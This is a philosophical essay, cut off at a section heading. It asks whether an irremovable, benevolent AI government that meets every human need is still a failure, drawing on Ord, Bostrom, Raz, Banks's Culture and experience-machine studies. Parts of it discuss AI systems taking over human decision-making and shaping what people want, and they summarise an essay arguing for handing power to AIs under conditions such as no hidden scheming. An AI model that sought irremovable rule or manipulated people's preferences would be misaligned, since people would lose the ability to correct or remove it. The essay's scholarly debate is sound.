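# Can a Benevolent AI-Run Order That Meets Every Need Still Be a Failure?

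## The question and a test case

Philosophers since Plato have debated whether people with wise and kind rulers can reasonably complain about having no part in ruling. Human rulers age, play favourites and die, so nobody could seriously promise permanent benevolent rule. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that were better than people at every task of government might make that promise believable. If such systems provided everyone with food, safety, health and company for as long as humanity lasted, would humanity have succeeded?

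Some philosophers would call such an order a success, because nobody's life would lack anything that makes a life go well. Others would call it a failure, for different reasons. Some think a good life includes running it oneself. Some object to any power that nobody can check, however gently it is used. Others think people should share in deciding what becomes of their society, or worry that an order closed to correction will keep whatever mistakes it started with. Looking for harm will not settle the disagreement, since all of them can accept that the order does no measurable harm.

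### The test order

This report uses one imagined case throughout, called the *test order*. In it, AI systems govern the world. They are capable and well-meaning, and they stay that way. They never drift or break down, and no faction takes control of them. They meet everyone's needs, and people are content. Nobody can change the order's course or remove it.

In the test case, Ines is fifty-two and lives in a harbour town run by benevolent AI systems, in a flat that nobody will ever take from her. A scan last spring caught a tumour early, and she is well. In the morning she teaches the cello to two children because she enjoys it; no one needs to earn a living. At lunch she reads that the systems will close the old harbour and build a tidal barrier across its mouth. She learned to swim there and would rather keep it, so she writes an objection. The systems reply at once, courteously and frankly,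 that the barrier will protect forty thousand homes, that the alternatives would do worse, and that they had already allowed for how much people like her would mind. She checks the reasoning and finds no fault in it. Work starts on Thursday. At dinner her friends talk about the harbour for ten minutes and then about other things, and if anyone asked, Ines would say that life is good.

She would have excellent reasons for saying so. But no objection from Ines, or from the entire town, could have kept the harbour open. The dispute is over whether this matters if the decision was good.

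"Needs" here covers food, shelter, health, safety, company and things worth doing, but not self-government. The case contradicts itself if self-government counts as a need, so the narrow reading avoids settling the question by definition. The case also contains no hidden victims. Michael Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, points out that a world its inhabitants favour might still hold huge numbers of suffering wild animals or digital minds. Such a world would be bad whoever ran it. Finally, the case assumes that the systems' goodwill lasts. Many AI researchers doubt that anyone could secure this, and a verdict on the test order applies to real AI systems only as far as that assumption does.

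Its nearest relative in recent writing is the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe: a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that harms no one, with war over and nature restored. They do not specify who governs there. The test order fills in that blank, and three variants fill it in differently:

- In variant A, people can vote the AI systems out. Every ten years they hold a ballot, and if a majority wants the systems gone, the systems hand over and go. No majority ever has.
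- In variant B, people approved the order once, at the start, after a long and honest debate, and cannot undo the choice. Ines was born eleven years later.
- In variant C, the order also shapes what people come to want. The systems tell no lies, but they design the schools, the stories and the artificial companions that children grow up talking to, and few adults feel any wish to take part in government.

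Variant A is the only one in which people can remove the order, and even there Ines cannot save the harbour this week. This variant tests whether a power that people hold but never use makes any difference. Variant B adds consent, which the plain test order lacks, and raises the puzzle of how one generation's consent could bind the next. Variant C raises doubts about the contentment itself, which looks like weaker evidence if the order produced it. Philosophers call wishes that people form by adjusting to the options they have *adaptive preferences*.

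### Catastrophic and diagnostic failure

A *catastrophic failure* involves plain losses such as extinction, collapse or mass suffering. People with very different ethical views could recognize one from records of deaths and harvests. A *diagnostic failure* has none of the ordinary signs of harm, and people can identify it only by judging an order against a standard the order does not meet. These are working terms, not established vocabulary. If the test order is a failure at all, it is a diagnostic one.

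A diagnostic failure resembles high blood pressure in that the patient feels fine and only a measurement against a norm reveals the problem. But doctors care about high blood pressure because it leads to strokes, whereas a diagnostic failure may never cause symptoms. Someone who believes that only welfare counts will say that a condition that never causes symptoms is not an illness. Much of the argument over the test order depends on whether that reply is right.

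The distinction concerns how a failure shows, so a failure of either kind can be large or small. If an order that picks all the street names and hears no appeals has failed, it has failed diagnostically, but in a very small way. At the other extreme, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a highly advanced technological society in which no being is conscious any more. It might appear to thrive to an outside observer, but on most moral views almost everything of worth would have vanished from it. Plain losses vary in size too. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage is enough for a disaster to count as a global catastrophe. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size within a generation or two. Aird points out that some of the very worst outcomes would not be global catastrophes in that sense, because they would bring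 no spike in deaths or economic damage, and perhaps nobody living through them would recognise them as catastrophes.

Other writers use "catastrophic" to describe the size of the loss. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use two reference values to separate catastrophic results of a misdirected AI agent from merely suboptimal ones. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The other, typically far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their sense, an agent is catastrophic when it undoes benefits that past human activity built up. Whether the test order could qualify depends on what human preferences include. If they include a strong preference for running one's own affairs, a contented world might score badly on this measure too. *Catastrophic failure* as defined above does not vary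 in this way, since it depends on visible losses.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to the distinction drawn here. It treats existential catastrophe as a group of related endpoints and describes a future by its biological survival, the capacity of its civilisation, and meaningful human agency. These features need not share a scale, and mortality alone cannot measure how severe an outcome is. The order in the test case does as well as possible on survival and capacity. How well it does on agency is open to argument, because Ines directs her own mornings but has no effect on the harbour.

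Moorhouse and MacAskill use history to argue that large failures can go unnoticed by the people inside them. Most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or rigid inherited rank, and often the wrong was not obvious even to the victims. This is good evidence that whole societies misjudge themselves, but it is weaker evidence about the test order. Slavery caused a great deal of suffering that anyone could have counted if they had thought it mattered, while the test order has no suffering of that kind.

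Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that political mistakes help create the will for change because people can see how bad things have become. A diagnostic failure has no visible signs, so even in variant A, where the ballot is real, voters might go for centuries without a reason to use it.

### Three meanings of "failure"

Critics who call the test order a failure may be making any of three charges, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

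They may mean that it falls short of what was possible. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer now, but the decision may have locked in a terrible loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value as a share of the value of the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. A delightful world could still score low. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher.

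They may mean that the order wrongs the people who live under it. A clerk who secretly takes over a competent adult's savings and invests them well makes him richer but still wrongs him. To show a wrong of this kind, a critic doesn't have to compare the order with a better world, but does have to identify a victim with a complaint. Falling short does involve a comparison with something better, and it can happen without a victim. If humanity stays on one planet when it might have filled a galaxy with happy lives, a great deal of possible value never comes about, yet nobody who exists is worse off.

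Or they may mean that the order is worse than no future at all. People who study *suffering risks*, the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale, are concerned with outcomes of this kind. The charge doesn't fit the test order, because its people are contented and it has no hidden victims. A critic can therefore condemn the order and still much prefer it to an empty planet.

### Bostrom's and Ord's classifications

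Two existing schemes include futures that go wrong without anyone dying. Aird's post for the research group Convergence Analysis, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, traces the term *existential risk* to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom's later definition covers early extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. He distinguishes four types. Humanity may die out early, stagnate before it reaches technological maturity (roughly the limit of what technology can do), reach maturity and then ruin its prospects, or reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Bostrom calls the last type *flawed realisation*, and the society without consciousness is an example of it.

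The test order would count as a flawed realisation, assuming that its rulers develop technology to the limit. (If they froze research for safety's sake, it would be a case of stagnation.) The order is beyond repair by stipulation, so the question is whether it has a flaw grave enough to be called "dismal". Bostrom's example gives little guidance because nobody is left in it to benefit, whereas Ines plainly benefits.

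Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives "but locked into a terrible form". He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The examples here come from the reference entry on the subject at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia. In a toy case from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but it lasts because no one can safely be the first to defy it. An *enforced* dystopia suits some people at the expense of the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most inhabitants want a *desired* dystopia.

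The test order's people are content, so if it is a dystopia, it is a desired one. Ord's examples of that type are a world that never recognises some key injustice, one locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and one where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. He does not list rule by kindly machines over people who can feel. It would fall under the first example if having no say in one's government is an injustice, but defenders of the order deny that it is.

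The variants raise further problems for the scheme. Variant A is recoverable, so the scheme does not cover it. Variant C still counts as a desired dystopia, even though the order itself produced the desire, because Ord classifies worlds by how many people want them, not by how those people came to want them.

The size of the loss matters to Ord in a way that it does not for a diagnostic failure, because he counts a loss as an existential catastrophe only if it leaves very little of humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis suggests calling permanent losses below that threshold "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that these may still be important. The verdict also depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum entry notes that a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might call a world a dystopia even if it permanently gave everyone the life of today's most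 privileged citizens, because much more happiness was attainable. The same utilitarian could condemn the test order because its population is too small or its happiness too mild, without caring who governs it.

Variant B also raises the question of whether anything went wrong on the day of the vote, only later, or never. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define such catastrophes *ex post*, by how things turn out, or *ex ante*, by what an event does to humanity's prospects when it happens. It also discusses whether an *ex ante* definition should measure lost potential or lost expected value. Suppose the voters had strong grounds to think that the AI systems would govern far better than people could. They gave up a great deal of potential by closing off every other future, but they may have lost no expected value and may even have gained some. The same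 vote can therefore be a catastrophe on one *ex ante* definition and an improvement on the other, even before its results are known.

### Five terms

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of good experiences, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that these accounts have similar practical implications today, but that their implications would differ in a civilisation able to design its own inhabitants.

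*Agency* is a person's capacity to form aims and act on them with real effect. *Co-authorship* means sharing in decisions about what happens to one's society. A hermit can have plenty of agency without co-authorship.

*Contestability* is people's power to challenge their ruler's decisions and get them stopped or changed. An appeal is an example of this, whereas a vote is an example of co-authorship. *Legitimacy* is the right to rule, which is different from ruling well. A usurper may run a country better than its lawful government did without having the right to rule it.

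A well-run company town can have some of these without the others. The company owns the houses, the clinic and the school, and families there live longer and more comfortably than people in the next valley, so their welfare is high. They have agency because they choose their trades, marry whom they like and can leave if they wish. They have some contestability because a regional court hears complaints and occasionally overturns an eviction. They lack co-authorship because the town has no council and no vote, and directors in another city decide its future. Legitimacy is doubtful at best, since the company's deed to the land does not obviously give it a right to govern the people who live there.

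## The case that meeting needs is enough

The families in the company town could answer an outsider's doubts by pointing to the clinic. They live longer than people in the next valley, and the outsider has yet to name anything they lack. A defence of the test order can start the same way, but it also needs two claims. The first is that a life like Ines's contains everything that makes a life go well. The second is that nobody has a right to rule, or to share in ruling, unless people fare better as a result. A person could accept either claim without the other, but anyone who accepts both will find nothing wrong in the harbour town.

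### Hedonism and desire theories

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They use "pleasure" broadly, to cover absorption in a cello lesson as well as a good dinner. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, valued pleasures largely by how strong they were and how long they lasted, while John Stuart Mill ranked some kinds above others. Both held that only experience counts, so two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good for the people living them.

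On this view, if Ines's days would feel the same under the plain test order and under variant A, where people can vote the systems out, the ballot adds nothing to her life. It could matter only by changing how she feels, such as by comforting her or by making her dread, every ten years, that her neighbours will use it. In variant B, the founding vote matters only for the pride the voters felt that day and any comfort Ines, who was born later, takes in hearing about it.

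For a hedonist, variant C, where the order shapes what people want, is at least as good as the other variants. In the plain order, Ines minds about the harbour for a while. If her schooling had left her with no wish to be consulted, she might have minded less, and a hedonist would have to count that as a slight improvement. Many people find this hard to accept, just as they find it hard to accept the idea of plugging into a machine that supplies perfect but illusory experiences. A hedonist can reply that we distrust manipulation because the manipulators we have dealt with wanted something from us, whereas the systems in variant C act only for our good.

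According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A desire is satisfied when the wanted thing comes about, whether or not the person ever learns of it. If Ines wants her mother's letters kept safe and they burn without her knowing, her life has gone a little worse on this view, though a hedonist would say it has not.

A desire theorist has to ask what people in the test order want, which the description only partly specifies. People can be content and still have thwarted wishes, as Ines does about the harbour. Her wish counts for little against those of forty thousand households that don't want to flood. But she may also want a say in what becomes of her town, and the order thwarts that wish every day of her life. The order does very well if few people want such a say, or if they want it only weakly. If most people want it strongly,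 the order permanently thwarts a strong and common wish, and the defender must weigh that against everything the systems provide.

Variant A satisfies a wish to be *able* to remove one's rulers, even if nobody ever removes them. A desire theorist can therefore prefer it to the plain order even when life in both would feel the same. Variant B satisfied the founders' wish to choose, but it doesn't satisfy any wish Ines has to choose as well.

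In variant C hardly anyone wants a part in government, so the order thwarts hardly anyone and ranks above the plain order on a simple count of satisfied desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed the problem with such counts. Suppose someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure and to supply it free for life. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. This would greatly increase the number of your satisfied desires, but almost nobody thinks it would make your life better.

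Parfit suggested counting only desires about how one's life as a whole should go. This handles the drug case but does little to resolve variant C, because the order shapes those desires too. Other philosophers count only what a person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. By that standard, variant C succeeds if its citizens would still endorse their upbringing after learning how the systems designed it and how they would have turned out with other upbringings. They might, but their present contentment does not show that they would.

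### Power judged by its results

Even if Ines's life goes well, we can still ask what entitles the systems to run her town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes two ways to judge a method of making political decisions: by its outcomes compared with those of other methods, or by qualities inherent in the method, such as fairness. *Instrumentalists* about political power judge only by outcomes.

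In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, the philosopher Richard Arneson accepts, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be a democracy, meaning roughly that all settled adults may vote and stand in free elections for the top offices. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. His *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) begins with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*: "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge gives a child to the servant who raised him instead of the mother who abandoned him.

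The word "feasible" matters most for the test order. Democracy compares well with today's alternatives, which are juntas, hereditary rulers and single parties. But if capable and reliably kind AI systems became a new alternative and produced better consequences than elections, the same premises Arneson uses to defend democracy would support AI rule instead.

Instrumentalists can add that a vote gives a person power over other people. If Ines could help save the harbour, she would be helping to decide whether other families' homes flood. We don't usually think anyone has a basic right to that kind of power. We ask surgeons and pilots to show they will use it well, and instrumentalists see no reason to ask less of voters.

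The argument has an awkward consequence for variant A. Let *p* be the chance that the systems have gone bad by the time of a ballot, and *d* the chance that voters notice and remove them, which avoids a loss *L*. Let *e* be the chance that voters remove good systems by mistake, at a cost *M*. Judged by results, and leaving aside the cost of holding it, the ballot is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *e* × *M*.

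In the test order, *p* is zero by stipulation, so the ballot could only do harm, and an instrumentalist should prefer the plain order, in which nobody can remove the systems. But if *p* is one in a hundred, *d* is a half, *e* is one in a thousand, and the two losses are equal, the ballot prevents about five times as much expected loss as it causes. The instrumentalist case for an irremovable ruler therefore holds only if we are nearly certain about the ruler or voters are very bad at telling good systems from bad ones.

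Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, rejects instrumentalism, arguing that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. An instrumentalist can agree that something else seems to bind us, but attribute that impression to long experience of what rulers do when nobody can vote against them.

### Raz's test applied to an AI ruler

Arneson compares forms of government, whereas the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how one person's instruction could bind another at all. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes this as the problem of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is the *service conception* of authority, in which rulers earn their authority by serving the people they direct. On this view, as Owens summarizes it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, letting someone else decide for you makes you more likely to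 do what you already ought to do.

Suppose one of Ines's neighbours keeps a boat in the old harbour, and the systems tell him to move it by Wednesday. To find out whether the instruction binds him, one can ask:

1. What reasons did he already have? He has reason to protect the boat, to keep his mooring as long as he can, and not to hold up a barrier that will protect other people's homes.
2. Does the instruction rest on reasons of that sort? It would fail here if it served only the rulers' convenience.
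3. Would he act better on his reasons by following the instruction than by judging for himself? Probably he would. He doesn't know when the dredgers are coming, and thirty owners who each picked their own day would get in one another's way.
4. Does getting this decision right matter more than making it himself? For the date of moving a boat, it seems to.

If the answers favour the systems, the instruction replaces the owner's own weighing of those reasons. He is free to think about them, but if he treats the instruction as one more consideration and then does whatever seems best to him, he brings back the mistakes the authority was there to prevent.

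Human governments pass the third question for some people and subjects but not others. A pharmacologist may know more about drug safety than the government does, and on Raz's view the government then lacks authority over her on that subject, though it may still have authority over her neighbours. Systems that were better than everyone at everything would pass the third question for every person on every subject, leaving the fourth as the main limit on their authority.

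The fourth question is whether the order meets Raz's own limit on authority, the *independence condition*, which says that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaker with a perfect record would still have no authority to tell Ines whom to marry. The test order seems to meet this condition, since it lets her make her own decisions about her friendships, her pupils and how she spends her mornings.

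The harbour is a harder case. A defender will say that the decision was never Ines's to make, because a mistake would flood other people, and independence counts for least when others suffer from the errors. A critic could answer that a town, like a person, should make some decisions for itself even if it makes them less well. Raz framed the condition around what individuals should decide, which leaves open whether a town can claim the same protection. Anyone who thinks it can may accept the service conception and still deny the systems authority over the harbour.

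Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". Ines might save far more money by obeying a gifted accountant, which would be an excellent reason to take the accountant's advice but would not entitle the accountant to give her orders. Other critics whom Raz answers think legitimate rule needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or shared membership of a community. Ines has never given her consent, unlike the founders in variant B.

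Even if the systems fully passed Raz's test, that would not justify everything in the test order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority distinguishes being justified in enforcing directives, having the power to impose duties, and having a right to rule that corresponds to those duties. Raz's test covers directives and the duties they create, but the systems closed the harbour without giving Ines any directive. The fact that a ruler passes the test now is also no reason to make that ruler impossible to remove later.

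### The case for handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) applies this style of reasoning to AI. It argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided those systems change their values in response to moral argument. The essay is a personal guest post by Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go.

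The essay gives three reasons. First, people can build AI systems to be honest and compassionate, with no obvious limit to how much, while evolution produced humans without any moral aims. Second, these systems could become far better at answering difficult questions, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in competition. Third, technology may soon change too quickly for human deliberation to keep up.

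Bentham's Bulldog does not propose to hand over power yet, and sets six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden schemes, either from good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from inspection of their inner workings.
- They are good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge.
- They remain willing to revise their values and have no wish to lock in the ones they happen to hold.
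- Their preferences are stable, changing only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
- They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on high-stakes decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping humans permanently in charge, with AI systems as advisers, to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The beginner would use the veto mostly when they disagreed with the better player. People would also ignore unwelcome moral advice, for instance about the suffering of wild animals, much as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it.

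The chess comparison is good for questions of fact but weaker for the harbour, because the rules of chess settle what counts as winning. Ines and the systems might agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much a place to swim is worth. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that moral questions may have right answers too, and that if they don't, the systems could work out a fair compromise among human values. A sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems able to find the right answers to important moral questions. On this view, even systems that missed the right answers would probably come closer than people do.

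The essay also roughly estimates what is at stake. An "optimal" world follows the right values, a "compromise" world follows a reasonable bargain among moral views, and an "unguided" world follows no particular values, much like ours. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has under a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world under a tenth of the value of a compromise, so an unguided world would achieve less than one per cent of the possible value. Most of the difference comes from digital minds, which might one day vastly outnumber people and whose interests human voters might neglect. If handing over power helped billions of these minds for each person who lost a say, the loss would look small. This conclusion depends heavily on the guesses behind it.

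The argument also supports the test order less than it first appears to. Ines's order exists to meet people's needs, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants the future to contain as much value as possible, and might regard a contented Earth beside an unused galaxy as an enormous waste. The essay favours a legal process by which people could take back control if the handover came early, and a possible settlement in which humans keep the solar system. The test order allows neither. If its systems never revise their values, it is also an example of the lock-in the essay warns against. A reader could accept the whole essay and still call the test order a failure because it creates too little value.

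### Banks's Culture

The best-known picture of a good life under AI is the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) puts its population at thirty trillion. Its people usually live for three and a half to four centuries, and they can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release drugs from their own glands by thinking about it. Nobody needs to work, and there is no money. Artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and many of the huge artificial habitats where most people live.

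Banks approved of the Culture. In an interview with the researcher Jude Roberts (2014), he said "La Culture: c'est moi". He described a practical utopia as a society run for everyone's benefit, "minimising suffering and maximising well-being", and thought that even hunter-gatherers could have one. The test order succeeds by a similar standard.

But Banks gave the Culture more than that standard requires. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue, everyone affected has one vote, and a supervising machine usually carries out the result. People can leave, and a large faction did when the majority voted for war. The Culture is closer to variant A than to the plain test order, and in some respects freer, since there Ines could have put the harbour to a vote. Banks also argued that a planned economy needs the "decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in setting its goals. Life aboard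 ship is less democratic. People there rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them.

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, gives the votes no such weight. He describes a "benevolent technocracy of AIs" that makes all the important decisions and leaves people to play. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* likewise says that the Minds govern the worlds where citizens live. These descriptions are compatible with the voting if the votes rarely concern anything important, or if people nearly always vote as the Minds advise.

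Heath mainly worries that life in the Culture lacks meaning, because work gives most people their sense of achievement and in the Culture all work has become a hobby. He argues that a hobby is fun but cannot give meaning to a life, because you could stop and it would make no difference. The Culture's remedy is Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations and often interferes in them for their own good. Contact lets people who lack nothing feel that their society is doing something worthwhile. Heath thinks this also explains why the Culture spreads. It needs civilisations that it can improve, and it improves them by making them more like itself, so he compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet.

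Banks accepted that people "hate to feel useless" and wrote that they would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty without Contact's good works. This is a problem for the test order, which governs the entire world and has no poorer neighbours to rescue. Heath overstates when he says that stopping a hobby changes nothing, since Ines's two cello pupils would miss her if she stopped teaching. But if the systems could teach them better, she may wonder whether the children need her or are being kind.

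The blogger Boris the Brave, in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, deliberately reads the books against their author's intent. The citizens are strangely alike for such a large population. Even Gurgeh, the misfit hero of *The Player of Games*, shares nearly all the Culture's values, and nobody uses the available technology to raise an army of like-minded clones. Boris the Brave infers that the Minds shape the population, probably through its genes, and that they have locked in the values of the Culture's founding Minds. On this reading, people are closer to pets than independent agents, and the Culture is variant C.

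The evidence for this reading is thin, because novelists leave things out for many reasons and Boris the Brave sets aside explanations based on storytelling. Banks's notes partly support it. Nearly everyone in the Culture carries engineered genes, although the changes he lists concern health, intelligence and pleasure, not obedience. AIs that turn out with personality problems can choose redesign, a smaller role or a constrained exile. A citizen would have trouble telling whether people endorse the Culture freely or were bred to endorse it, since life would feel the same either way.

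### What the defence must still explain

The defence has to show that "needs" covers everything that matters to a life. The narrow list in the test order includes things worth doing, but Banks's remark about uselessness suggests that people may also need their efforts to make a difference. The systems can make people *feel* useful, which will satisfy a hedonist, but if people need to *be* useful, systems that do everything better have taken away something that comfort can't replace. A desire theorist can count this as a loss for people who want to be useful. But a defender who adds being useful to the list of needs must then ask whether the test order meets every need.

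The defence also has to justify assuming that the ruler stays benevolent. The test order is benevolent by stipulation, but people choosing a real system would need evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that in 500 years we will either be dead or know whether we have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims we intend. Survival would be good evidence that the systems did not aim to kill us. It would be much weaker evidence against a diagnostic failure, which kills nobody, or against a later change in the systems' aims.

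Commenters on Forethought's newsletter raised related doubts. One thought it would be difficult to verify that alignment holds robustly and forever. Another feared that whoever controlled the systems could capture every institution at once, no matter how virtuous the systems had been. Bentham's Bulldog proposes requiring several companies' systems to agree before they act and having outside investigators check for collusion. This would make capture harder, though systems with similar training might share the same faults.

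Small risks also add up in an order that nobody can end. If the systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going bad each year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. A defender can fairly say that human governments have gone bad much more often. People could accept that, prefer the systems to any human government, and still want to keep the ballot in variant A.

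## The case that a good life needs agency and achievement

If people need to *be* useful, and not only to feel useful, the test order may fail to provide what it promises. Ines has health, safety and company, yet her life might still be going less well than she believes. Critics who argue this way don't have to appeal to rights or justice. They agree with the order's defenders that welfare is what counts, but think the defenders have misunderstood it.

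These critics have to show that a good life contains something besides good experiences and that the test order leaves it out. Most start with a thought experiment about a machine.

### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version he added that they would forget having plugged in. Nobody outside would need them, because everyone else could use a machine too. Nozick asked whether his readers would plug in for life.

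As an argument against hedonism, it runs:

1. If only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, then a life with more pleasure and no more pain is better for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine has more pleasure than life outside, and no more pain.
3. Life in the machine is not better for the person who lives it.
4. So something other than pleasure and pain affects how well a life goes.

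A hedonist has to reject the third premise, which Nozick supported mainly by expecting his readers to refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that refusals can't prove the premise, since something isn't valuable in itself just because most people value it. Refusals work better as evidence, because most people seem to care about living in contact with reality, and perhaps the best explanation is that it matters. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would. But if something else explains the refusals equally well, the argument is much weaker.

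### What people choose, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited their responsibilities, which are a good reason to stay out but not evidence that staying out would make their own lives better. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found mistakes of this general kind in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

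The best-known rival explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for it by telling students that they were already living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives. Only 13 per cent did when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

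The results don't fit any simple theory. People who cared only about reality would have left in all three cases, including prison, and people who cared only about keeping things the same would never have left. The groups were also small, with about 24 students each, so the 13 per cent who chose prison were three people.

Weijers tried to design a fairer case. A stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Of 82 students, just under 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for him, compared with 16 per cent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version. *There's No Place Like Home*, a later set of slides (Weijers 2019), attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point shift to removing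 distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to balancing the status quo. Even if choosing for a stranger also reduces status quo bias, that bias explains only part of the shift.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed another problem. Boris's machine life was far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could recommend it and still think reality is good for him, just not good enough to make up for so much lost pleasure. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally long and equally happy and put the case to 81 people online. This time 73 of them, or 90 per cent, chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist ought to say. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference.

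Hedonists have better replies. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people are making a moral judgement here, because a man in the real world can do some good. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe another difficulty in *Freebie Problem*. In Rowland's version, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, so even someone 99 per cent sure that only pleasure counts should choose it, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality *some* weight, but they might give it very little.

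Other experiments suggest that the weight depends on what people would give up. Weijers offered 140 American adults a machine life that was much more enjoyable than their own and free of illness, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. In this group, 68 per cent thought they should accept, although they would meet only simulated versions of the people they loved. Weijers infers that we care more about people than about reality.

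In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with two pills. They found that 29 per cent of participants would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that made them feel wonderful and left them in the real world, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their abilities. The last figure best supports the critics of the test order, because it suggests that people want to be able to do things. A hedonist can answer that capable people tend to enjoy themselves more.

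### Why the test order is not an experience machine

Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it does not yet count against the test order, because Ines isn't floating in a tank. Her friends are real, her tumour was real, and her pupils really are learning the cello. The critics still have to name a good that she lacks. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that Nozick's thought experiment can support either a desire theory of welfare or a theory on which some goods are objective.

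Nozick thought that we refuse the experience machine partly because we want to *do* things, not just experience doing them. He also imagined a *result machine*, which would bring about in the real world anything you could have brought about yourself. It involves no illusion, since a novel it produced would exist and a friend it protected would be safe. Such machines disturbed Nozick because they would live our lives for us.

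The test order is much more like a result machine. Ines's town might have spent twenty years arguing about a tidal barrier, raising the money and learning how to build one, but under the test order work starts on Thursday.

### Achievement as a part of welfare

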